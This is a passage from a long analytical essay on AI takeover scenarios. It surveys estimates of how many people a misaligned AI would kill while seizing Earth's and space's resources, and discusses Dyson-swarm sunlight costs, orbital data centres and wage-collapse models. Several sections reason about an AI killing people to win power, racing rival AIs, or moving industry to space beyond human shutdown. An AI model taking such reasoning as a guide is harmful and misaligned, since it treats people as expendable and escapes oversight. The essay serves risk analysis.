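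Other researchers have discussed both faster and much slower growth. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for industry doubling every week. They describe three phases: AI directing human workers, machines that copy themselves, and manufacturing that places individual atoms. The last phase would need the technology that Drexler and Smalley argued about. *The limits to explosive growth*, an essay from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that AI will speed up science and growth but disagrees with theorists of explosive growth "by orders of magnitude". Its criticism of models in which growth comes from new ideas applies less to Binder, who assumes no research at all.

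Binder's estimates are better evidence about what is possible than about what will happen. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him for Forethought about the series, and the person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same point.

### The cost of waiting

Space is expanding faster and faster, so there is a distance beyond which nothing that leaves today can ever arrive, even at the speed of light. The philosopher Toby Ord puts this distance at about 16.5 billion light-years in *The edges of our universe* (2021). A probe that left a year later would fall one light-year short of it, so the volume of space within reach would shrink by one part in 5.5 billion. If this region contains about 20 billion galaxies, the AI can reach three or four fewer galaxies for each year it waits.

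By this estimate, an AI delayed by a month loses about 15 trillionths of everything it could ever reach. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us*, Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, which by the same estimate is equivalent to saving between two days and five and a half years. He thought keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year". He added that people with MIRI's views, which he considers implausible, might expect a delay of only hours or days.

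Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's notes. He thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources as a result. His estimate allows the AI to expand at full speed until it can build shelters, slow down while it moves people into them, and then carry on, even if the oceans boil. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth of those resources, but many people would consider that death.

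Saving the Earth's environment would set the AI back more. In a comment on Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt guesses that the delay would be less than three years, and probably less than one, because the AI could do more of its growing in space. With a three-year delay, the AI would lose about half a billionth of the galaxies it could otherwise reach.

These delays depend on how advanced the AI's technology is. With today's methods, the economy in Binder's model can grow at a rate of up to 1.15 a year on the present mix of energy, which is mostly fossil fuels, but only 0.48 a year on solar power. An industry of today's size could grow about 74-fold in under four years by burning all the recoverable fossil fuels, while the same growth on solar power would take about nine. An AI that avoided fossil fuels to protect the climate could lose around five years, though this is an overestimate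 because it ignores the rising cost of extracting the last fuel. If solar technology doubled every few weeks, the delay would be far shorter. Even a five-year delay would lose the AI only about a billionth of the reachable galaxies.

One commenter on Redwood Research's notes objects that a billionth of the reachable galaxies could still be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. If he values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, he buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of his fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly preferred people to survive might likewise prefer the galaxy far more. Another commenter estimates how much computing people would displace, assuming that each person needs 100 times their own weight in supplies and equipment and that a kilogram of matter could do 10³⁵ operations a second. In one second, the matter needed to keep someone alive could instead do as much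 computation as all of today's computers could do in three billion years.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different sort of caring, in which an AI would devote a billionth of its resources to people however much it had. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no such tendency, but says people often do. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The computation given up would also be a tiny share of the total, though enormous in absolute terms, since the matter that the commenter allots to all 8.3 billion people is about one part in 90 billion of the Earth's mass.

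Both sides largely agree on how long the delay would be, but they disagree about whether the AI would weigh the loss as a share of its total resources or as a number of stars. This disagreement doesn't matter for an indifferent optimizer, because it places no value on humans and so would accept no loss to spare them.

### How many people would die

Greenblatt starts his estimates of deaths from industrial expansion with his 85% chance that an AI would have a small motive to spare people. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive would fail to save them because the AI was impatient, was racing against other AIs, made a mistake or never got round to it. He notes that people and organisations rarely look after their tiniest priorities. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to save people.

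He then adjusts for the roughly 30% chance of a much stronger motive, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. These adjustments give the 25% chance of mass death from expansion, including a 15% chance of extinction. The AI might also kill people to win or keep power, or because it wanted them dead. With these included, he expects about half of the people now alive to die after a takeover, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

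He has since become more pessimistic. In a later comment on Redwood Research's notes, he puts the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad as death to them, at perhaps 35%, and the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25%. He sees only about a 35% chance that the AIs themselves would care enough to use a ten-billionth of their resources on people. Much of his remaining optimism comes from trade. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would make it worthwhile for an AI that cared about such trades to keep people alive, although no one has any evidence about what aliens would trade for.

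Levin expects either few deaths or extinction or close to it. He gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Besides his argument that people would fight back, he points out that hospitals, power grids and armies limit the damage until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. He compares this to airline accidents, few of which have an intermediate death toll, because most kill nobody and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the pros and cons so carefully, since today's models often seem confused or malicious when they defy people.

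Levin's figures seem to include futures in which no AI takes over, whereas Greenblatt's do not. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. We get the same number if all of his 63% consists of futures without a takeover and the AI kills half of humanity, on average, in the intermediate cases. Part of the division he describes would then be between futures with and without a takeover, which isn't evidence about the value of the Earth's resources. The plane comparison is also imperfect, because an AI might choose to protect some people, while a plane crash involves no such choice.

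All of these percentages, including Greenblatt's 85% and Levin's 29%, are individual judgements and were not derived from data. The arithmetic is useful mainly because it shows which judgement matters most. In Greenblatt's case, it is the chance that an AI would have even a small reason to spare people, because it would give up so little by sparing them.

### What would make the pull stronger

Rivalry could make a short delay matter much more. Christiano thinks war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A few days' head start barely changes how many galaxies AIs as a whole can reach, but it can change which AI gets them. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size. If the industries double every month, a month's head start makes one twice as large as the other. If they double every year, it makes one only 6% larger. An AI that would give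 up 15 trillionths of its future to save people might not accept being half the size of its enemy.

The AIs could avoid the race by agreeing to divide the universe between them, but a commenter on a post by Soares pointed out that such an agreement might leave people out. With the race over, each AI would again have to decide whether people were worth a small delay. Soares doubts that long fights over resources would happen, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

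An AI with a high discount rate would also have more reason to take the Earth's resources. Greenblatt counts an AI as impatient if a month's delay would lose it much more than one part in a million of the value it could get. This is a very low threshold, since an investor who discounts the future at 5% a year loses about 0.4%, or 4,000 parts in a million, from a month's delay. An impatient AI would see almost no value in galaxies that its probes would take millions of years to reach. Most of the resources it cared about would be in the Solar System, and the Earth would be a much larger share of them. However, Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs have less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people.

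By the growth formula, a head start from Earth is worth the most to a weak AI, because its own industry is small. People also pose the greatest threat to a weak AI. Christiano worries that weak AIs might carry out threats, or kill because they had no other reliable way to stop people from resisting. But he thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself almost completely from humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt guesses that, if expansion did not cause extinction, the takeover would kill about a quarter of humanity on average. Those people would die because they were in the way, and the AI might have no use for their bodies or land.

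But a weak AI would also need people the most. Human workers run most of the world's mines, power stations and factories, and Binder expects that factories might hire more people during the first years of a robot boom. An AI that killed these workers before it had robots to replace them would lose much of the head start that the Earth's industry could give it. The danger may therefore be greatest after robots can keep industry running but before the AI's industry is so large that the Earth's resources barely affect its growth. Growing from today's energy use to 1% of the Earth's sunlight would take more than six years if industry doubled every year, or less than seven months if it doubled every month.

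## Cost comparisons between Earth and space

Once an AI had robots that could build for it, it could put its next mines and power stations on the Earth or in space. According to the abundance argument, it would choose space, where nearly all the matter and sunlight are. Schmidhuber expected intelligent AIs to be interested mostly in each other, but he also gave this economic reason for them to leave. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he wrote that space is hostile to people but friendly to suitably designed robots, and that it holds far more resources than the "thin film of biosphere" on the Earth, which catches under a billionth of the Sun's output. He thought some AIs would stay fascinated by life, at least until they fully understood it, while most would build self-copying factories in the asteroid belt and beyond. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports that he made the same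 prediction that year in a speech to an AI summit.

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that fighting over the Earth would cost an AI far more than fetching the same materials from elsewhere. The post predicts that a superintelligence would move to places such as orbit or the asteroids and want resources that people can't understand, which the post jokingly calls "hyperwaffles". People would carry on farming and trading with each other until it seemed as if superintelligence had never happened.

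Ugo Bardi makes a biological version of the argument in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with Anthropic's Claude. He starts from a 1934 experiment in which the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of single-celled Paramecium in a flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Bardi thinks people and AIs now compete for land in this way, but that AIs will find much better energy in space and leave most of the Earth to people, as forest gives way to grass at the treeline. However, trees stop there because they can't grow any higher, and AIs could still use solar panels on farmland.

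Space does have advantages. A solar panel in an orbit that never enters the Earth's shadow receives more than seven times as much sunlight as an average panel on the ground. It does not have to withstand rain, rust or mud, and nobody lives there who would resist its construction. Lifting material off the Moon or an asteroid also takes far less energy than lifting it off the Earth.

The abundance argument is much stronger for sunlight than for rock. The separation post correctly puts the Earth at 0.0003% of the Solar System's mass and energy, but nearly all the rest is the Sun. The Earth has about 1/450 of the planets' mass, and most of the remainder is hydrogen and helium in the giant planets. The Earth also has 2,500 times the mass of the asteroid belt, so an AI that wanted several planets' worth of rock would soon have a use for the Earth's.

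The cost of lifting material out of Earth's gravity also protects people less than it seems to. It is a good reason not to ship Earth's rock into space, but an AI that covered farmland with solar panels and ran its computers next to them wouldn't have to lift anything.

### Using both

Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us* that the AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, because "it can just harvest both". Under the marginal test, if a site in space is easier to harvest, that affects only which one the AI uses first. Similarly, oil costs much less to pump in Saudi Arabia than in the North Sea, but companies drill in both because both make money.

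The order could still matter a great deal to people alive at the time. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a collector made from Mercury's material takes only days to gather the energy used to lift and refine that material, while a solar panel on the ground takes a year or two to generate the energy used to make it. The first figure leaves out manufacturing, so the real gap is smaller. But if it is still large, an AI with few machines would do better to send them all to Mercury until it had surrounded the Sun, which takes about three decades in Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable. The finished swarm would then block the Earth's sunlight, and the farmers would starve even though no machine had touched their fields. The abundance argument could therefore be right about where the AI builds, and the disaster would still only be delayed. At one point the separation post claims little more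 than such a delay, saying that the Earth only needs to be slightly harder to take apart than everything else "to buy time".

An AI would also have to get into space from the Earth. One reader of the separation post objected that asteroids are harder to reach than things on the Earth, and that people needed vast amounts of farming and strip-mining to satisfy even their higher wants. Another reader thought that a young superintelligence might blot out the Sun for "a year or ten" to get the computing power it needed to learn to live without the Earth. The author replied that separation is a possible end state and that the transition would be extremely dangerous. The author also listed conditions under which the argument fails, such as an AI running short of resources early on or having a goal that requires things people value. The first condition is serious because a new AI with little industry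 of its own would benefit most from the Earth's factories and fuel.

Schmidhuber also expected a huge variety of AIs, with partly conflicting goals, adapting to new niches under intense competition. Life on Earth spread this way into hot springs and deep rock, although there were easier places to live. If AIs spread like that, the few that specialised in planets would still take people's land, even if nearly all the others left for the asteroid belt.

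The last advantage of space, that nobody there would fight back, depends on how much the AI would lose by fighting a war. In the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's sunlight essay, one critic argued that even a much stronger side usually loses more by war than by compromise. The critic doubted that an AI could kill people at no loss to itself. Others replied that its losses would be close to nothing if it could design a virus that spread around the world before anyone had symptoms.

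A war for land could gain an AI energy overall even if the fighting used a lot of it. Solar panels with 20% efficiency covering all the world's cropland would produce about 560 terawatts. If the war used as much energy as the world now uses in a year, the panels would make up the loss in less than two weeks. The risk of losing the war, or of losing factories it couldn't quickly replace, would be a much better reason for the AI to avoid it, but that risk shrinks as the AI gets stronger.

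### The price of a gap

An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could save people by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky worked out what this would cost in his reply to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and who often say that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is big. From the Sun, the Earth covers a fraction of the sky equal to

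(R/2d)²,

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,370 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, 150 million kilometres. The result is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky compared this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he put at $170 billion. The same fraction of that is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

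The amount of sunlight the AI would give up depends on where it puts its collectors. The formula treats the Sun as a point, as one commenter on LessWrong noticed, but the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth. For people to see the whole Sun through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres wide, more than twice the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Most of the light passing through it would miss the Earth. A gap that size lets out about 14 millionths of the Sun's light, which is 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure and equivalent to about $2.3 million of Arnault's money. The gap would also have to follow the Earth around its orbit. If the AI instead kept a permanent band clear, it would lose about 0.7% of the light, equivalent to $1.3 billion. The AI could reduce the loss to the equivalent of about $77 by putting more collectors farther out to catch the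 light that missed the Earth.

A gap that let sunlight through wouldn't be enough on its own. Another commenter pointed out that the swarm would give off its waste heat as infrared, so the Earth would receive its normal sunlight plus about the same amount of infrared. If the planet absorbed both, it would warm by nearly 50 °C. The AI would have to direct the heat elsewhere or put a filter in front of the Earth that let only visible light through. A filter as wide as the planet would have about a 300-millionth of the swarm's area, so it would also take few resources, but somebody would have to design and maintain it.

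These corrections make no difference to an indifferent optimizer, which would refuse to give up $77 just as it would $1.3 billion, because it would get nothing in return. They matter only for an AI that cares slightly about people, because they determine how much it has to care. Even for that AI, the share is small. It might eventually have the light of other stars too, which one commenter estimated would reduce the gap's share of everything it owned by a factor of about 10²⁰.

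### Whether the AI wants to

Arnault does give to charity. One commenter put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times $77, so it would have been correct to guess that such a rich man would spare something for the poor. Another commenter replied that his gifts go to things like the rebuilding of Notre-Dame and French food kitchens, so a stranger who asked for $77 would still be disappointed. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent $77 each on random things, he would run out of money before paying for three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

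This reply is a good answer to the claim that wealth alone makes people generous, but a weaker one to Christiano's view, because humanity would not be one random cause among billions. People would have made the AI, and their planet would be in its way, so it would have to do something about them. One commenter proposed a different comparison, in which you founded a company that earned $77 a year, Arnault seized it and built it into his fortune, and you asked him for a $77 pension so that you wouldn't starve. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree. Another commenter imagined the AI, a future GPT-100, answering that if it gave people an Earth, all the GPT-99s would want one too. But a million claimants, at half a billionth of the Sun's light each, would use less than a tenth of a percent of that light.

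National parks show that people do leave valuable land alone. A commenter noted that the Earth's share of the planets' mass is probably no larger than the parks' share of the Earth's land. The Earth has about 0.2% of the planets' mass, while national parks cover more than 3% of the United States. Others objected that governments tend to choose land that is worth little for anything else, though some parks contain timber and minerals that companies want. The parks are evidence that a small concern can restrain a powerful group for a long time, but people like walking in them, and an AI might have no similar reason to preserve the Earth.

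For people to survive, the AI would also have to care enough to pay for what they need. One commenter described an AI willing to pay a dollar for a person's survival. If its industry were dismantling the Earth, air and food would have to be manufactured and would cost more than that. The AI might also want to harm people. Another commenter asked why an AI with a slight wish to respect weaker creatures wouldn't have an equally slight taste for watching its enemies suffer, and said he might prefer extinction to that risk.

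Even an AI that cared nothing about people might spare them if it suspected that it was in a simulation built to test how it treated its creators. A commenter thought the AI would surely put the chance of this above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the reward for passing matched everything the AI could take from the Sun, that chance would justify leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. But the AI would have to guess what the simulation's makers wanted, and they might reward efficiency, in which case leaving a gap would count against it.

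Yudkowsky largely agrees with his critics about Arnault. He writes that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wanted to. So both sides agree that the size of the Solar System can't save people from an AI that gives them no weight. The critics think a small weight is likely and would be enough. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us*, thinks getting an AI to give people even that small weight would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

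### Data centres in orbit

Engineers have recently begun to estimate what it would cost to run AI in space. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its AI chips on satellites in an orbit that follows the line between day and night, where their solar panels would get almost constant sunlight. Semafor's *Google wants to build solar powered data centers in space* reports that Google plans to launch two test satellites in 2027, each with four chips, and that the team thinks the idea could become economical by 2035. Travis Beals, who leads the research group, told Semafor there was "no certainty".

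According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator in early 2026 for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. Blue Origin and several start-ups have similar plans, and a Chinese project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has launched 12 satellites and run one of Alibaba's language models in orbit. Filing an application costs little, so SpaceX's request is better evidence of its ambition than of its costs.

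Google's paper *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) finds that SpaceX's launch price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass the company has launched has doubled. At that rate, a tenfold fall in price takes a little over ten doublings, or a more than thousandfold increase in total mass launched. If SpaceX and its competitors maintain this rate with large reusable rockets, the price could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s.

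The paper then compares the cost of launching a satellite, spread over its life, with what American data centres pay for power, which is $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year. The Day After AI's *Google Explores Space-Based AI with 81-Satellite Solar Clusters* reports the paper's launch estimate as $810 to $7,500, based on several existing satellite designs. The table converts these figures into dollars per watt and adds two rows for comparison.

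| Cost | Dollars per watt per year |
|---|---|
| Power for a data centre in the United States | 0.57 to 3.00 |
| Launch to orbit at $200 per kilogram | 0.81 to 7.50 |
| Launch to orbit at $2,000 per kilogram | 8.10 to 75 |
| Nvidia B200 chips, spread over five years | About 6 to 8 |

The lowest launch prices in the mid-2020s were roughly $2,000 per kilogram. At that price, just launching the satellites would cost several times as much as power on Earth, and in the worst case more than a hundred times as much. At $200 per kilogram, the two ranges overlap, but the lowest launch estimate is still above the lowest power price.

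The row for the chips assumes that each costs $30,000 to $40,000 and draws 1,000 watts. The chips cost more than the electricity that runs them, and an operator has to buy them wherever the data centre is, so free sunlight would save only the smaller part of the bill. A failed chip is also much harder to replace in orbit than on Earth.

Google's paper compares the cost of launch at $200/kg with the cost of electricity on Earth. It leaves out the cost of building the satellite and says that it isn't a full economic analysis. *The $200/kg Threshold* explains that people often misread the figure as a claim that a data centre in space would be cheaper than one on Earth at that price. Google Research's summary, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, is looser, because it says that the cost of "launching and operating" the data centre could match the energy costs on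 Earth.

Independent researchers have been more cautious. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a megawatt of computing in orbit would need thousands of square metres of solar panels and radiators, and tens of kilograms of spacecraft per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt and $200 per kilogram, launch costs $8 per watt, or $1.60 per watt per year over five years. Building the satellite would add $40 per watt even at $1,000 per kilogram. Each $1 per watt spent on operations or on sending data to and from the ground cuts what the operator can afford for building and launching by about $25 per kilogram.

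The paper concludes that orbital data centres could compete for ordinary customers on the ground only if the spacecraft were light, cheap, heavily used and long-lived. They could make sense much sooner for work that starts in space, such as sorting satellite images before sending them down, because that saves on communication. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which the European Space Agency partly supported, describes space data centres as technically feasible today but cites recent studies that found them not yet competitive on cost.

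### What present prices can show

These estimates are decent evidence about an AI that still depended on today's factories and rockets. Power and computing would be cheaper for it on the ground, as they are for companies now, so it would probably expand there first. This supports the reply that the Earth is the cheapest place to start, for the period when such an AI would be competing with people for the same power stations and land.

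Today's prices are poor evidence of what a superintelligence would pay later. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes at least 33 million joules, or about nine kilowatt-hours, which costs around 50 cents at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Even the $200 per kilogram that Google hopes for is 400 times as much. The difference pays for rockets, staff and the fuel needed to lift other fuel, and an AI with plenty of robots could cut much of it. It could also avoid most launches by sending up one small factory and making the rest from lunar or asteroid material. But the same robots would make solar panels and chips cheaper on the ground too, so we can't infer from today's prices whether Earth or space would gain more.

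Physics is a better guide over the long run, and it favours space. A solar panel there will always get several times as much sunlight as one on the ground, and machines in space can spread out to shed their heat, while heat produced on Earth can escape only through the planet's fixed surface area. If machines on the ground gave off heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the planet absorbs, about 60 times the world's present energy use, the Earth would warm by about 0.6 °C. An AI that wanted thousands of times more energy than that would have to leave Earth. The heat would endanger people long before then, and an indifferent optimizer would have no reason to leave early.

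The marginal test leaves out one way that easy access to resources in space could help people. An AI that cared slightly about people, or had a satiable goal, might leave the Earth alone if it gave up almost nothing by doing so. Easier access to space would give such an AI less reason to use the Earth.

### Speeding up space development

The economist and blogger Noah Smith (not the Smith who proposed a swarm built on Mars) has suggested deliberately making that choice easier. His *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025) explains why he isn't very afraid that superintelligence will destroy humanity, and Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes his suggestions. He asks why a superintelligence that could use all the world's water, energy and land would leave any for people. One of his answers is to change its constraints so that it competes less with people for scarce resources.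 People could do this by speeding up the development of space, which is much less hostile to robots and computers than to humans. He notes that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and others are already trying to put data centres there.

Smith's other answer is that an AI able to rewrite its own goals might not want the resources at all. It could give itself a goal that can be satisfied, reach what Smith calls a *bliss point*, and become "a harmless stoner". He thinks people are already moving in this direction, since richer societies spend more of their money on services and less on goods. Despite this shift, the mass of things people have built is still doubling about every 20 years. An AI that wanted paperclips would also judge any change to its goals by how many paperclips would result, so it would have no reason to become content with fewer. Smith's suggestion that developers might build AIs able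 to change their goals is more promising for an AI that already wanted to feel satisfied than for one that wanted something in the outside world.

The space proposal doesn't depend on AIs choosing to be content, and it would probably help in some cases. Data centres in orbit would not compete with homes and farms for electricity and land. An AI that cared a little about people would lose less time by sparing the Earth if there were already factories on the Moon. But putting 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit, about twice what all the world's data centres used in 2024, would mean launching about 4 million tonnes at 40 kilograms per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, the launches would cost $800 billion, not including the satellites and chips.

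The proposal also creates a safety risk that the quoted passages don't discuss. Today an AI that turned on people would still depend on them for mines, chip plants and repairs. A self-sufficient industry in space would end that dependence and put the machines where people would struggle to reach them or switch them off. It would also let someone start building a Dyson swarm sooner. If an AI gave people some weight, more industry in space would reduce the resources it gave up by sparing them, but for an indifferent optimizer it would mostly remove a reason to wait before turning on people.

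## Economic models of people outbid for land, energy and food

In the market version of the argument, an AI industry could take over farmland without attacking anyone, by offering more rent than farmers can pay.

### The rent on one person's cropland

The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland, or 1,900 square metres per person. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over the year, compared with the 36 watts a panel could produce in average sunlight, mainly because of the gaps between rows. One person's share of cropland could supply 19,000 watts, 190 times the 100 watts of food energy a person eats. Over a year it would generate about 166,000 kilowatt-hours, worth $8,300 at five cents each.

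Planted with wheat, the same plot produces about 0.7 tonnes a year at average yields, worth $140 at $200 a tonne. At these prices, a joule of wheat costs about as much as a joule of electricity. The panels earn 60 times more because they capture far more of the light.

But a solar company can't spend all its revenue on rent, because it has to pay for panels. Suppose building and running the solar farm costs four cents per kilowatt-hour. The company could then offer up to one cent per kilowatt-hour for the land, or $1,700 a year. If robots made panels almost free, it could offer nearly the whole $8,300. A wheat farmer could match these offers only if wheat became much more expensive. The table assumes that the farmer also spends $100 a year on seed, fertiliser and other costs, and that a person living on wheat alone eats 225 kilograms a year.

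| Case | Highest solar rent for the plot | Wheat price the farmer would need, per tonne | One person's wheat for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's wheat price | Not applicable | $200 | $45 |
| Solar power costs four cents to produce | $1,700 | $2,600 | $580 |
| Solar power costs almost nothing to produce | $8,300 | $12,300 | $2,800 |

The poorest tenth of the world's people live on less than about $3 a day, or $1,100 a year. In the middle case, wheat alone would take about half of that income. In the last case, they couldn't buy enough food to live, while someone with the world's average income of about $14,000 could.

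Solar companies don't outbid most farmers today because demand for the power is far too low. Panels on all the world's cropland would generate about 45 times as much electricity as the world now uses, and the price would collapse long before they covered it. Companies could also build first in deserts, where land is cheaper. The example therefore works only if a buyer keeps paying five cents for almost unlimited power and the cheaper land is full or too remote.

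AI workers could create that demand. If an AI that could do a person's job needed 1,000 watts, the plot that feeds one person could power 19 of them. To keep the plot as farmland, the person would have to outbid the owners of those 19 AIs.

### What would happen to wages

Whether people could afford this depends on their income, which for most comes from work. For most of history, wages stayed close to the *subsistence wage*, the lowest wage that buys the food, shelter and energy a person needs to live. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains why. Land was fixed and technology barely improved, so each additional worker added less to output than the last. The population grew until an extra worker produced just enough to survive on. After the Industrial Revolution, technology and machinery grew faster than the population. Labour became the scarce input, and wages rose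 along with output, which grew roughly 20-fold.

Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that the earlier conditions could return with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. His model uses a standard formula for an economy's output,

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1.

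Here L is labour, including AI workers; K is capital, such as machines and buildings; W is land or anything else that investment can't increase; and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which in this formula is aY/L.

Suppose that AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000 while land stays fixed, and that landowners receive 5% of all income (c = 0.05). Output rises about 700-fold. Wages fall by only 29%, so a modest improvement in technology could restore them. But the rent on each hectare also rises about 700-fold, so an hour of work pays for a thousandth as much land as before. A general improvement in technology doesn't change this, because a higher A raises wages and rents by the same proportion. Average wages could therefore look healthy even if workers could no longer afford anything that takes much land to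 produce.

Technology would help if it reduced the land people need. If a factory could turn electricity into food at 10% efficiency, feeding one person would take 1,000 watts, or about 100 square metres of solar farm instead of 1,900 square metres of cropland. The electricity would cost about $440 a year at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Most forecasts of starvation assume that people would still eat crops, but an economy that could automate all work might well have found a cheaper way to feed them.

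Barnett gives a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. In the short run, he thinks AI workers might multiply faster than the railways, factories and other equipment they need, which would make each worker less productive. But AI could also build equipment and speed up research, so he thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI. He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

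That calculation shows that growth must end eventually, but we can infer little from it about 2125. Faster research would bring the limit closer, but the formula doesn't include a date for reaching it. He acknowledges that the probabilities are guesses. They also allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management.

His more important point is that AI workers could keep wages below human subsistence. In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay that low for long, because people die or have fewer children, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. AI workers can keep the economy going on wages that cover only their own energy and hardware.

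In a simplified model in his slides *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek (2018) treated people and machines as two populations that share an economy's output, which depends partly on a fixed input such as land or energy. In one case, where machines are not very productive, the two compete for resources. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) discussed how to save humanity from the "Malthusian destiny" that might follow superhuman AI.

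### When the last task is automated

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as machines take over human work. In the model, all work consists of small tasks, each requiring a certain amount of computation, and machines take over increasingly complex ones. The tasks complement each other, so when machines do some cheaply, human work on the rest becomes more valuable. Wages therefore rise at first, but they later fall if automation outpaces the building of new capital, because too many people are left competing for the remaining tasks.

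Long-run wages depend on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, machines eventually perform them all and wages collapse. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages may rise forever. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, an economy that reaches full automation within five or 20 years grows about ten times as fast as one that continues on past trends, but its wages collapse. If production also requires a fixed input such as minerals, growth stalls too. Society could reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing.

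In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a less gloomy result. He assumes that computers can do any job with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. A worker's wage then equals the value of the computing needed to replace them. If replacing an accountant takes 100 units of computing, and each unit could otherwise produce $1 of output an hour, the accountant earns $100 an hour. Nobody would pay more, and a firm that paid much less would lose the accountant to a competitor. But wages stop rising while computing and output keep growing, so workers' share of income approaches zero.

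Today's prices give only a rough idea of that cost. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. A B200 chip does about 10¹⁶ simple operations per second and costs roughly 75 to 95 cents an hour, including electricity, when its price is spread over five years. By those estimates, replacing a person would take between one and a hundred chips and cost from under a dollar to nearly $100 an hour. No software yet lets a chip do everything a person can. If such software existed, firms would bid up the price of chips until enough new ones had been made, which would temporarily raise the limit on wages.

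Restrepo proves that total wages in this model can't fall below their level before AI, although some workers may earn less. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked there as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can.

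He points out that the proof fails if land or energy is scarce. Workers in the zone would need fields and power stations, and they would have to match the rents AI firms offer for them. He expects this problem to be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. That is plausible for energy, at least until waste heat becomes a problem. It is harder to see how AI would expand the supply of land, except by making food or energy with less of it.

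Philip Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* explains why these models give different results. Wages depend on whether robots replace people perfectly or still make human work a little more productive. They also depend on whether doubling both labour and capital doubles output, or raises it by less because natural resources run short. The table uses three of his formulas, in which AK measures the work that capital can do and BL, set to 1 here, measures the work that people can do.

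| Assumption | Output | Wage when AK = 0 | Wage when AK = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots still help people a little, resources plentiful | (√AK + √BL)² | 1 | 11 |
| Robots replace people perfectly, resources plentiful | AK + BL | 1 | 1 |
| Robots replace people perfectly, resources scarce | √(AK + BL) | 0.5 | 0.05 |

When robots still help people and resources are scarce, wages could rise or fall. Without scarce resources, a person's wage need not fall even if a robot can do the same work for a little electricity, because the electricity would become valuable for how much work it could do. The common intuition that nobody would hire the person overlooks this rise in the value of electricity.

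Trammell thinks scarcity is a weak force at present, since only a small share of the economy's income pays for natural resources. That reasoning is fair for an economy near today's size but weaker for one thousands of times larger, because the share could rise sharply if land had no good substitute. Wages could also fall without land becoming scarce, if investors moved money out of the tools that make people productive and into machines that work alone. For example, a firm might stop maintaining its offices and build data centres instead.

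### Comparative advantage

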